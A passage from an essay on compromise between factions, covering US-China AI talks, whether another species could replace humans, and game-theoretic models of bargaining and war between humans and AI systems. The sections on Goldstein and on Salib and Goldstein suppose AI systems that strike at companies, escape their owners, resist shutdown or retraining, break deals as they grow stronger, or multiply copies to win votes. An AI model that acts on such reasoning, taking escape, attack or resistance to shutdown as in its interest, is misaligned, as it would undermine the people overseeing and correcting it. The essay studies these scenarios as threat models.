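The United States and China agreed in late September to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel to warn each other about serious incidents. In mid-November they had still not settled how the channel would work, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report incidents and then agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on.

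Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

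| Step | What it involves | What makes anyone comply |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Controls, audits and board oversight at six companies | Reputation and the threat of later laws |
| US–China incident channel | Warnings about serious AI incidents | Mutual interest, with details unsettled in mid-November |
| Agreement on military AI, as Bessent described it | Human involvement in major decisions | The two leaders' word |
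| Federal Trade Commission investigation | An inquiry into possible unfair or deceptive practices at AI companies | Legal power to demand testimony and documents |
| US chip controls | Limits on China's access to advanced chips | US law |

The measures with legal force are therefore the ones the US government imposed by itself. The chip controls also show how little the two countries have compromised. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent kept export controls out of the talks when he proposed the warning system in September. In Chadefaux's terms, the two sides are trying to manage accidents without bargaining over power.

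Their promises also depend heavily on the two leaders. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem as long as they were both in charge, but Trump has only two years left in office, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

It is hard to say how much of this the incidents caused. They clearly influenced the accord, in which the companies promise to keep their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. But the White House also wanted to calm public opposition to data centres, and Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission's investigation, which became public in September, had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

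The US–China talks also built on earlier diplomacy. Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that AI came up, though only lightly, when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, two months before the attack. The incidents probably gave the talks more urgency and a concrete purpose, much as the tsunami did for negotiations in Aceh.

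### A disaster could also slow the race

Tomasik considered the opposite possibility, that a severe disaster would slow technology by making the world poorer, leaving more time to think about its risks. Advanced AI looks vulnerable to this. It needs enormous data centres, and factories in Taiwan make most cutting-edge chips. A war over Taiwan could make both countries more eager to race while destroying much of what they need to do it.

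Extra time helps only if the disaster delays the technology more than it delays an agreement. Suppose AGI is 10 years away and a workable agreement would take 12. A disaster that sets AGI back by five years allows time for the agreement if it sets the negotiations back by less than three. If it leaves the countries too hostile to talk for a decade, AGI still arrives first. Tomasik added that progress and prosperity can make people wiser, less hostile and better at monitoring technology, and he found the overall effect very unclear.

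Poverty may not stop a determined government either. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the Second World War and suffered a famine soon afterwards, yet it tested an atomic bomb in 1949 with the help of stolen American designs. A government in that position today could seize the chips its companies already own and use them all for one military project, even if nobody could make new ones for years.

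## Replacement of humans by another species or civilisation

Some disasters could leave no humans to compete or negotiate. An AI system that killed everyone would probably take humanity's place, but a pandemic that killed everyone would leave the Earth to other animals. How far human interests were met after such a pandemic would depend on whether another civilisation arose, what it valued, and whether its factions could compromise.

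### The chance of another civilisation on Earth

In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik guessed that if humans went extinct, another species from Earth would have about a 10% chance of colonising space. Insects and bony fish appeared around 400 million years ago, and the Earth should support complex life for roughly another billion years. Even if no animals more intelligent than insects survived, evolution would have more than twice as much time as passed between the first insects and humans.

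A disease that killed only humans would leave evolution with a better starting point for producing another civilisation. Tomasik compares animals by their encephalisation quotient, a measure of brain size relative to body size, which is about 7 for humans. Around 35 million years ago, the quotient of the ancestors of whales and dolphins rose from 0.5 to 2.1, and some of their descendants reached 4 or 5. Large brains have therefore evolved more than once, but they may not be enough for a civilisation. Tomasik finds it hard to imagine a species keeping written records under water, and he notes that dinosaurs lasted at least 135 million years without producing an advanced civilisation.

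The economist Robin Hanson was a little more hopeful. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), he thought it possible that another mammal would produce "a society we would respect" within a few million years. He still regarded human extinction as a great harm, because such a society might never appear.

Hanson's own figures suggest a longer wait. Over the last half billion years, he reports, the largest brains doubled in size about every 35 million years. At that pace, a brain the size of a chimpanzee's, about a third as large as a human's, would need some 55 million years to catch up. Evolution can go much faster, since the brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in size within a few million years. But Hanson attributes human success to a large social brain combined with hands that could use tools and mouths that could form words, and that combination may be harder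 to repeat than a large brain. Evolution also favours intelligence only when it helps animals survive and reproduce, as Bussiere (2016) points out in *What species would become dominant on Earth if humans died out?*

### What one success can prove

Human existence is weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Even if intelligence is rare, anyone who asks how easily it evolves must live on a planet where it did.

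In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) modelled the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence as steps that had to happen in order, each with a constant chance of happening in any given period. They had no good estimate of the average wait for each step, so they started by assuming that every order of magnitude from a few minutes to 10 billion billion years was equally likely. They then updated these odds using dates from the fossil record.

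Very short expected waits for the evolutionary steps fit the fossil dates badly, because the steps took hundreds of millions of years. Expected waits far longer than the Earth's lifetime fit well, because observers exist only on planets where every step happened early enough. With three or four steps, the model put about 99% of the probability on rates that would have given the Earth less than a 1% chance of producing intelligence in time.

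If other animals outlive humans, much of this improbability no longer matters, because life, complex cells and sex already exist. Suppose only the last step has to happen again, and that it takes m billion years on average. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, the chance that the step happens again in that time is 1 − e^(−1/m).

| Average wait for human-like intelligence | Chance of a repeat within a billion years |
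|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 63% |
| 2 billion years | 39% |
| 9.5 billion years | 10% |
| 100 billion years | 1% |
| 1 trillion years | 0.1% |

Tomasik's 10% matches an average wait of 9.5 billion years if every new civilisation colonises space. The fossil record can't show which row is right. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also ran a version in which intelligence could evolve only after vertebrates had moved onto land, about 340 million years ago. This made short waits more likely, but left over 60% of the probability on rates so low that intelligent life had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of evolving.

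That pessimism comes largely from the starting assumptions. If a model allows waits of billions of billions of years and the data can't rule them out, those waits keep much of the probability. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that how seriously to take the longest waits depends only on the starting odds. Their result would also not hold under the self-indication assumption, a disputed principle that gives more weight to theories on which more observers exist. They avoid it partly because it would favour almost any theory, however strange, with a large enough population.

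### Whether humans are holding other species back

The model also relies on the assumption that an event that happened only once was probably unlikely. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, arguing that the first species to succeed may take over the niche and stop others from following. Humans may have done this by driving other hominins to extinction, perhaps including the Neanderthals.

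Some successes may also have disappeared without trace. About 100 million years ago, an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own version of the structures that plants use for photosynthesis, long after the ancestors of plants acquired theirs. Biologists know of only three such species. If they had died out early in the Earth's history, nobody would know that this step had happened twice.

If humans are the main obstacle to another technological species evolving, human extinction would remove that obstacle. But humans can't have prevented one from evolving before they existed, and land animals lived for hundreds of millions of years without producing a known civilisation. Mills and colleagues reply that the remains of a very old industrial society might be too faint to recognise. They also suggest that human-like life had to wait for the right conditions, such as enough oxygen in the air.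 These are reasons to doubt that the evolution of another technological species is nearly impossible, but they do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model.

Experts disagree too. In a Big Think article, the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris thinks human-level intelligence might well evolve again, given how cleverly crows, dolphins and octopuses behave, while Ord calls re-evolution "a much smaller chance than people imagine". 93 forecasters put the chance of another intelligent civilisation on Earth at 40% (Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct, will another intelligent civilization evolve while Earth remains habitable?* (2022)). This is consistent with Tomasik's number if one in four new civilisations reached space. However, the forecasters have little incentive to be accurate, because nobody will be around to score the forecast.

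### Aliens as replacements

Successors could also come from another planet. Mills and colleagues note that even slow ships could cross the Milky Way in about 100 million years, roughly 1% of its age. The absence of visitors suggests that nobody nearby has spread that far, although astronomers have searched only a tiny part of the sky for signs of technology.

The chances of a new species on Earth or an alien civilisation replacing humans depend on which step in human evolution was the hardest. If it was the origin of life or of complex cells, aliens are rare, but a new species on Earth would not have to repeat that step. If it was human-like intelligence, both kinds of successor are unlikely. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that humans may be the only civilisation in the observable universe if intelligent life elsewhere has to pass through similar steps.

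Forecasters on Metaculus estimated how long it will be before humanity's descendants meet "grabby" aliens, meaning civilisations that expand rapidly and take over what they reach. The median forecast was about 6 million years, with a range from 404 years to 286 billion years. Humans could bargain with these aliens over who gets which galaxies, but only if humans had not gone extinct before the aliens arrived.

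### What a new species would value

Tomasik thought a successor could be kinder than humans if it resembled bonobos, or crueller if it resembled chimpanzees or killer whales. On balance he expected it to be less compassionate, because humans judge other species by something they themselves value unusually highly. Compassion is one of the things humans value most, and a species picked at random probably cares more about something else.

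Part of this argument would work for any species and any value. If a species were equally likely to care most about any of ten things, there would be only a 10% chance that another species shared humans' top priority, whatever it was. A species that valued loyalty most could likewise argue that humans would probably not share its priority.

But to build a civilisation, a successor would almost certainly need to live in groups, learn from others and work with them. These habits encourage some concern for others, so its values would not be random. Tomasik himself expects social animals to develop norms of fair play, regardless of how caring they are. Mills and colleagues list prosociality, or behaviour that benefits others, among the traits usually associated with human-like intelligence. They cite a comparative study that found no higher mental ability in humans without some precursor in other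 animals.

This makes human compassion look less exceptional, but a precursor may be far less than the full trait. Helping a relative or a hunting partner also differs from caring about strangers, let alone wild insects or simulated minds. A successor could plausibly share the human interest in fairness within a group and still ignore most of what Tomasik's animal welfarists want.

A replacement civilisation might also organise itself very differently from ours. Orbiter contrasts the collective life of a bee colony with the hierarchies of great apes, and suggests that a civilisation would inherit strengths and weaknesses from how its ancestors lived together. A species descended from something like bees might have few internal disputes but no practice in making deals with outsiders.

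### Whether successors would compromise

The researcher Simon Knutsson suggested to Tomasik that successors might be more peaceful than present-day humans. A species that fought endlessly would be unlikely to colonise space, so the species that did would mostly be good at cooperating. In *Civilizational filters and distribution of values in the multiverse*, Oesterheld raises the similar possibility that collapse and extinction affect which values are common among surviving civilisations.

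To see how strong this effect could be, imagine 100 intelligent species, half of them peaceful and half violent. If 20% of the peaceful species and 5% of the violent ones reach space, 10 peaceful species get there for every 2.5 violent ones, so 80% of space-faring species are peaceful.

Tomasik replied that a species could stop fighting without becoming kinder. A dictatorship could suppress its opponents, or members could be fiercely loyal to their own group and care nothing for anyone else. If such species were as likely to reach space as the peaceful ones, the share of peaceful species would stay at 50%. Hanson's account of economic growth supports only part of Knutsson's argument. Hanson thinks a productive society needs ways to coordinate large numbers of people, but these include firms and governments, which can coordinate people who have little say.

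If endless fighting keeps a species out of space, then humans who colonised space would be unusually cooperative too. So although Knutsson's argument gives some reason to expect successors to be more peaceful than humans are today, it gives no reason to expect them to be more peaceful than the humans who would otherwise have colonised space.

### The values that expansion rewards

Reaching space may favour cooperation, but spreading through it might not. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes how competition can take the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. For example, early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years they displaced most hunter-gatherers or forced them to take up farming.

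Competition in space could work in the same way. Settlers who spent resources on art, happiness or caring for animals would have less left for building the next ship. Over time they might lose out to settlers who cared only about making more copies of themselves. This would also be bad for compromise, because a faction that wants only more copies, like Tomasik's paperclip faction, gains little from a deal except the resources it saves by not fighting.

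Assadi lists three conditions that could prevent this outcome. A world government could ban the most ruthless practices, rival powers could agree to restrain themselves, or defence could become so strong that each group could safely ignore the competition. But even a species that had settled its own disputes would face the same problem whenever it met a civilisation from another planet.

The pressure may be weaker than it looks, because almost any goal gives an agent a reason to expand first and pursue the goal later. Space is also expanding, which limits how many galaxies anyone can reach and so how long the race can last. If one civilisation travelled 0.1% more slowly than another, it would be only 10 million light-years behind after the faster one had travelled 10 billion light-years. It could still settle about 99.7% of the volume that the faster one could, if no rival blocked its way.

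*The Convergent Path to the Stars* suggests that a series of nearly winner-takes-all races, together with other filters, may leave space-faring civilisations with a fairly narrow range of values. If so, replacing humans with aliens would make less difference to the distant future than it seems. But this is speculation about civilisations that nobody has observed. Forethought's example of two groups devoted to different gods also shows that similar values do not guarantee compromise.

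### Promises to an extinct faction

Extinction removes a party from the bargain, because the dead can't retaliate against cheating, carry out inspections or offer rewards. On Tomasik's curve, a faction with a 1% chance of winning gets about 6 points from a deal, and a faction with no chance gets nothing.

People can start to break promises before anyone dies, because a shorter future gives them less reason to keep their word. Hanson's example is a judge who would normally refuse a bribe but might take one to save his own life. Others then expect thieves to go free, so they stop investing in anything that someone could steal.

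Living people keep promises to the dead. Courts enforce wills, heirs can sue, and most people want others to respect their own wills. This system depends on survivors who have their own reasons to maintain it, and if humanity went extinct, no heirs or courts would remain.

Suppose humans buried a library of everything they knew about metals and medicine, along with a request to reduce the suffering of wild animals. A species that dug it up 50 million years later could use the knowledge and ignore the request. The library would be a gift, and it would help the animals only if the finders already cared about them or came to care by reading it. Later species might also never find the library, since Mills and colleagues expect little of an industrial civilisation to remain.

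Humanity's successors might honour a request left by humans in the hope that whoever came after them would respect their own wishes. Treutlein's work on trade between distant agents relies on a related idea, that an agent can treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that others who think alike will do the same. Such cooperation needs no enforcement, but the successors would have to reason in this unusual way and work out what humans had wanted.

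Some human interests would be met even if nobody were left to act on them. If people vanished, forests would grow back over fields and cities, and deep ecologists would get much of what they want on Earth, at least until another civilisation arose. But animal welfarists would get almost nothing, because reducing the suffering of wild animals takes continual work.

### How much a successor would be worth

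Even a likely successor can't fully replace humans for a faction that thinks the successor's future would be worth much less. Suppose that if humans avoid extinction now, they have a 50% chance of settling space, and that if they fail to settle it, nobody does. If humans go extinct, the probability that a successor settles space is either 10% (Tomasik's guess) or 40% (the Metaculus forecast for any new civilisation on Earth). An empty universe is worth 0, and the values of all other outcomes are invented.

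| What the faction cares about | Space settled by humans | Space settled by successors | Expected if humans survive | Expected after extinction (10% chance) | Expected after extinction (40% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human culture | 100 | 50 | 50 | 5 | 20 |
| Any intelligent civilisation | 100 | 100 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| A goal that successors would serve better | 100 | 200 | 50 | 20 | 80 |
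| Preventing suffering, which it expects settlers to spread | −100 | −300 | −50 | −30 | −120 |

The first two factions prefer human survival in both cases. The third prefers extinction if the chance of a successor is above 25%. The fourth prefers extinction only if that chance is below about 17%, because it fears a crueller civilisation more than a human one. At Tomasik's figure of 10%, this faction would prefer human survival only if successors were more than five times as bad as humans. Tomasik similarly concluded that the prospect of a new species would probably not dominate his calculations unless that species was several times worse than humans.

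Tomasik also insisted that nobody should support a catastrophe even if a calculation like this favoured it, because so many other people care deeply about preventing one.

The existence of aliens would, in some cases, make human survival matter less to the total value. If aliens were certain to settle the same region whenever humans didn't, a faction that valued an alien future as much as a human one would expect a value of 100 whether or not humans survived. A faction that cared about human culture would still lose half of that value if aliens took humanity's place.

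Compromise among the successors would also change the result, but perhaps only slightly. Suppose a group that shared a human faction's values held a fifth of the power in a new civilisation. On Tomasik's curve, that group could expect 20 points from fighting and about 33 from a deal. If the civilisation has a 10% chance of existing, the deal raises the human faction's expected value after extinction from 2 to 3.3, compared with 50 if humans survive.

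## Artificial intelligence as a successor or a bargaining partner

Unlike a species that evolved after human extinction, an AI system that replaced humans would first exist alongside them, and the two sides could bargain during that time. Humans would control the data centres and the power supply, and the system could offer its work, such as designs for new medicines.

But the system would probably grow stronger while the two sides bargained, so a deal that suited both at the start might not suit the system for long.

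### Why humans and AI systems might fight

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applied Fearon's model of war to AI systems that have roughly human abilities, can plan around what others will do, and have goals that conflict with human ones. He left out much stronger systems because they would lose almost nothing by fighting and so would have no reason to bargain.

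AI systems would not need a government to fight a war. Goldstein suggests they might begin with strikes at the companies that use them, then pool their money and set up forces to protect one another. They might also fight a civil war inside a weak state.

Humans and AI systems could easily misjudge who would win a fight. Suppose fighting would destroy 20% of what is in dispute, and the AI systems put their chance of winning at 60% while humans put theirs at 70%. The AI systems will refuse anything below 48% of the total, and humans will refuse anything below 56%. These demands add up to 104%, so no split satisfies both. When fighting would destroy 20%, no deal is possible if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125%.

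Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such errors. Developers often measure AI systems with multiple-choice tests, and nobody knows how to turn a test score into a chance of winning a war. Humans and AI systems have never fought each other, and even developers have little insight into how their systems reach decisions. Some people may also assume that software will always obey, and so put humanity's chance of winning at 100%. In the example, they would never offer the systems more than 20%, however strong the systems really were.

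An AI system could also become much stronger soon after making a deal. More data and computing power have improved AI models fairly predictably overall, but Goldstein notes that some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew. Systems that improve other AI systems could speed up these gains. The expected gain in strength gives the other side a reason to attack early, as it does when a country is recovering from an epidemic.

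Some concessions would shift power. Winning the right to improve itself would strengthen an AI system in the next round of bargaining, and accepting an off-switch would weaken it. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on either issue. Fearon's work on ceding land in small pieces suggests that gradual concessions might still be safe, but a sudden jump in the system's ability would be riskier, like ceding the only mountain pass.

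If a war did start, it might be hard to limit. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies limit wars by relying on focal points, obvious stopping places, such as a shoreline, that each side expects the other to respect. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

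Humans and AI systems may be unable to agree to spare each other's civilians and cities, because AI systems may have neither. Their data centres may be inside human cities, and a ban on biological weapons would protect only humans.

Goldstein proposes remedies for each problem. War games and better tests of military ability could help the two sides agree on each side's odds of winning a war. Limits on how fast AI improves would reduce power shifts. To create focal points, he suggests separating military from civilian AI systems, giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica, or publishing a list that matches each human city with a group of data centres. He would also encourage trade and let AI systems take part in democratic institutions, because democracies rarely fight each other.

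Giving AI systems a territory might backfire by giving them somewhere to build up their strength. Limits on AI progress would be hard to adopt because countries and companies that are racing each other would have to agree to them. Better tests have neither drawback, but they can't prevent a war that starts because both sides correctly expect power to shift.

### Replacing one large bargain with many small ones

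Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib developed the idea about trade into a formal model in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026). The model starts from current law, which treats an AI system as its owner's property. If a system shares 40% of its owner's goals, the owner gains by replacing it with one that shares 80%. The system cannot keep anything it earns, so it gains by escaping.

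In the model, "attack" means trying to disable the other side permanently. For humans, this includes shutting an AI system down or retraining it. The numbers are invented, but their order matters.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI systems alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | 1,000 each | AI systems 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI systems leave humans alone | AI systems 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

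This is another prisoner's dilemma, so each side attacks and gets 1,000, although peace would have given each 3,000. Threatening to punish the systems makes no difference, because they already expect humans to shut them down.

A law against deleting AI systems might not help much either. Suppose humans could still exploit the systems' work under such a law, with payoffs of 1,500 for the systems and 3,500 for humans. The systems would still do better to obey than to rebel, which would get them 1,000, and humans would still do better to exploit the systems than to leave them alone, which would get humans 3,000.

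But this works only if a one-sided attack is worth more than 4,000. If it were worth 3,999, humans could not give the systems more than 1,000 and still keep 3,000. The law also benefits AI systems at humans' expense, so the systems would expect humans to repeal it.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. No court could enforce a contract not to go to war, because the winner could destroy the court. But courts could enforce small exchanges, such as computing time for a vaccine design. In the model, each side gains 3 from every exchange, so after 1,667 exchanges each has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

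| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | 1,000 each | AI systems 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI systems trade | AI systems 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

This calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say discounting would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but that is true only if both sides are very patient. If δ is the discount factor from one exchange to the next, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994.

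If the two sides trade once a day, a side that values next year about 80% as much as this year is patient enough to keep trading rather than attack. If they trade only once a year, even a 0.1% yearly risk that the relationship will end makes attacking more profitable. Whether a side does better by attacking therefore depends on how much the two trade in a year compared with what one of them could seize.

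Trade can also fail even when it is worth more than war, because a side that expects an attack is still better off attacking. If trade is worth 5,001 to each side, a side should trade only if it is 99.9% sure that the other will too. If trade is worth 10,000, a side needs to be only 17% sure.

Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant these rights before AI systems become dangerous. This would show that humans intended to trade, because they would be paying for work they could have taken by force.

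One objection is that law has little effect on powers that nobody can punish, as realists in international relations say of states. Salib and Goldstein reply that law does influence the companies, judges and police who would deal with AI systems. They add that a law can show each side what the other plans to do, even if it can't change what either would gain from a war. This is a good answer while war would do serious harm to both sides, but not once one side can win easily.

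Salib and Goldstein also point to evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the idea that trade discourages conflict, but neither case involved a group that could make copies of itself or suddenly become far more intelligent.

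### When the odds change after a deal

Suppose an AI system has a 20% chance of taking control from humans and values resources in proportion to their amount. If fighting destroyed nothing, the system would value a guaranteed 20% of all resources as much as the gamble. If fighting destroyed 10% of resources, the gamble would be worth only 18%, so the system would prefer the guaranteed 20%. Humans would also do better under this deal, keeping 80% rather than the 72% they could expect from fighting.

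Now suppose that after the deal the system improves until its chance of taking control is 99.9%.

| System's chance of taking control | System's expected share from fighting | Humans' expected share from fighting | Shares for the system that both would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 72% | 18% to 28% |
| 50% | 45% | 45% | 45% to 55% |
| 99.9% | 89.9% | 0.1% | 89.9% to 99.9% |

The system has 20% and can expect 89.9% by fighting, so it gains by breaking the deal. The two sides could still make a new deal that leaves humans up to about 10%, because fighting would destroy that much. But a system this strong might be able to win with very little damage. If taking control destroyed only 0.1% of resources, humans could keep at most about 0.2%.

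Humans who saw this coming would have a strong reason to fight while the system's chance of winning was still 20%. If they fought then, they could expect 72% of resources every year. If they waited, they could get at most all the resources this year and about 10% in each later year. Fighting now is better if their discount factor is above about 0.31, which does not require much patience. But humans may not act as one faction. A company that earns money from the system, or a country that relies on it against a rival, might refuse to shut it down.

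Trade could preserve the original deal, but the system would keep to its 20% share only if trade with humans were worth at least another 70% of all resources to it, or 3.5 times that share.

Salib and Goldstein think trade could stay valuable even after AI systems become better than humans at everything. They give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She is better off paying an accountant $300 to spend an hour on them, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI system might pay humans to maintain its computers so that it could save its chips for more valuable work.

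This works only if human workers do not use up whatever the system is short of. People can live without AI chips, but they need energy. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a system short of energy might seize the power supply and let people starve. Even if chips are the shortage, the example shows only that hiring humans is better for the system than doing the work itself. Alice can't take the accountant's house, so the example doesn't show that hiring humans is better than taking everything they own, which a powerful AI system might be able to do.

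Rights could also help a system become that powerful. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would bar AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight and from spending their wealth on weapons or political influence. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the system escape control, even if the violation had not yet caused harm.

Humans could also make war more costly, for example by preparing to cripple the production of advanced chips if AI systems attacked. If fighting would then destroy half of what was in dispute, even a system with a 99.9% chance of winning would accept a deal that left humans with half. But a system that strong might find a way to disable the threat first.

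If the precautions failed, granting rights would only delay the war until humans were weaker. Salib and Goldstein think the risk is worth taking, because in their model war is almost certain without rights. Humans get a payoff of 1,000 from war now and at least 5,000 from lasting trade, so granting rights is the better choice if it has more than a 20% chance of bringing lasting peace.

In the table, humans with an 80% chance of winning can expect 72% of resources from fighting now and 80% from a deal that lasts. If a failed deal would leave them with nothing, they should accept one only if it has more than a 90% chance of lasting. The case for rights is therefore weaker when humans could still win a war without destroying much.

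### Votes and shares for minds that can copy themselves

AI systems could also multiply far faster than any human population. Salib and Goldstein, citing work on digital minds by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, note that reproducing an AI system is as easy as copying and pasting. If 1,000 digital minds doubled every month, they would outnumber the world's people in about two years. In a country with 100 million human voters, a million digital voters growing at that rate would be a majority within seven months.

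The relative sizes of Lebanon's communities took decades to change. Children can also grow up to disagree with their parents, whereas copies of an AI system might share its goals and act as a single faction from the start.

Giving each individual a share has the same problem as giving each one a vote. Suppose a fund pays equal amounts to nine people and one digital mind, so the digital mind gets 10%. If it makes 90 copies of itself, it and its copies together get 91%.

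Copying an AI does not necessarily increase its faction's power. If 1,000 copies have to share one computer, they may get no more done than the original did. Giving each copy an equal vote could then give control of the government to a faction that would lose a fight, and humans would have reason to take those votes away. If each copy had its own computer, anyone who could afford enough computers could win an election by running more copies.

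Giving AI systems a fixed share of the seats in parliament, such as 20%, regardless of how many systems there were would remove the political reason to make copies. But the balance of power could still change, as it did in Lebanon. If fighting would destroy 10% of what was at stake, the systems would have reason to accept 20% only while their chance of winning was below about 22%.

Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI systems a right to reproduce. They take no firm position on voting rights but point out that foreign companies and immigrants can make enforceable contracts without being able to vote. Goldstein's proposal to bring AI systems into democratic states would therefore need either limits on copying or a voting rule that does not count every copy.

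### Using AI to enforce agreements

Advanced AI could also make it easier for factions to keep promises. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* suggests that AI far more capable than humans could help people write "iron-clad contracts" at very little cost. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes ways this might work. A country could build an AI system that would carry out an agreement even if the country later changed its mind. Other systems might check each side's compliance without revealing that side's secrets.

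These tools would be most useful for agreements that factions make before they know who will win. In Forethought's example, the United States and China have equal chances of gaining control of 10,000 units of resources, and the loser will have 1 unit. Each country's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its resources, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is therefore worth as much to each country as a guaranteed 100 units, and both would much rather have 5,000 each.

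An even split is better for both countries as long as neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning. With the same values, a country with a 20% chance would accept as little as 6 units, far less than a fifth of the total, while one with a 99.9% chance would demand about 9,900. The countries therefore have the most to gain from a deal while the odds are close but, like parties before an election, they need one that the winner will keep.

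Reliable enforcement may not arrive early enough, because the countries would have to trust AI tools that nobody had tested for long. Forethought's alternative is for rivals to grow at the same pace, so that neither can win by breaking the agreement once. Private deals also face legal obstacles. Courts in common-law countries typically don't enforce contracts over future income, according to Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*

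Two countries might build an enforcement system that both trusted. Humans would find it harder to make an enforceable deal with a misaligned AI system, because any AI they used to enforce the deal might side with that system.

### Why more owners can mean larger gains

Enforcement helps little if the factions have nothing to gain from a deal. This seemed likely for groups that value resources in proportion to their amount, but Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes moral public goods as an important exception. These are things that many people want for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries.

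In one thought experiment, a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with happy civilisations, which everyone values. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of happy civilisations, so without an agreement they all choose simulations. If they all switch to happy civilisations, each person gets a million galaxies worth a thousandth as much to them, which is 1,000 times better by their own values.

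If N people have equal resources and each values a private project k times as much as the shared good, an agreement to fund the shared good multiplies the value each of them gets by N/k. If k is 1,000, a million owners would each gain a thousandfold, but 500 owners would do better funding their private projects. A war or an AI takeover that left a few people in control could therefore eliminate the gains from compromise without destroying any resources.

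Forethought also works through an example with $100 trillion and 10 billion people. In the example, everyone wants some basic comforts and, beyond those, values private projects 5 billion times as much as the shared good.

| Who controls the money | Basic comforts | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people without an agreement | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
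| 10 billion people with an agreement | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Spreading power widely won't produce the shared good here unless people can also agree to pay for it. Each person would prefer to keep their own money while everyone else contributes. A contract that required everyone to sign would fail if one person refused. If it required only 90%, many people would hope that enough others signed without them.

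AI-enforced contracts would not solve this problem, because they bind only the people who sign them. Someone might even alter their own mind to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would expect them to pay for it. Forethought therefore favours wide voting rights combined with a government that can tax people, even though this forces some to pay for things they don't value.

The benefits of spreading power also depend on what people want. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, no matter how much those causes achieve, and an agreement would not make them give more. If private wants are easy to satisfy completely, a single ruler might spend more on the shared good than billions of people would, because only one person's private wants would have to be met first.

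If agents treated their own choices as evidence about others' choices, as in the kind of cooperation Treutlein studied, they would have no reason to leave the funding to others. Even a single ruler might then fund the shared good, but only if they accepted this unusual reasoning.

Better enforcement could also make extortion more dangerous, because a group that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out a threat, even when it gains nothing by doing so.

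## Recovery after collapse, and whether preventing catastrophes promotes compromise

Contracts need an enforcer, whether a court or an AI system in a working data centre, and a severe catastrophe could destroy both. Survivors would have to feed themselves and then rebuild their technology. To make reliable deals again, they would also need institutions that stop the strong from breaking promises, and those might not recover even if the technology does.

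### Rebuilding technology

In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik describes civilisation in general as fairly robust. It emerged separately in several parts of the world, including China and the Americas, and when an empire fell another often replaced it. He is less sure about industry, because no two industrial revolutions have been completely independent. Survivors would have books explaining how machines work, but earlier generations would have used up the coal, oil and ores that are easiest to reach.

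Hanson thought this would matter little, since past growth rates do not seem to have depended much on natural resources. He estimated that once survivors could share innovations and grow as fast as early farmers did, they would return to the present level of population and productivity within 20,000 years. Tomasik objects that growth may stop if resources fall below some minimum, but he still leans towards Hanson's view.

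Historians disagree about whether modern technology was likely to develop even the first time. GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (Nick Beckstead, 2015) reports interviews with several of them. David Christian thought that a species able to pass on large amounts of knowledge would almost inevitably learn to use fossil fuels. Joel Mokyr thought the Industrial Revolution needed an unusual scientific culture that arose in Europe, and that without it nobody would ever have developed antibiotics or computers.

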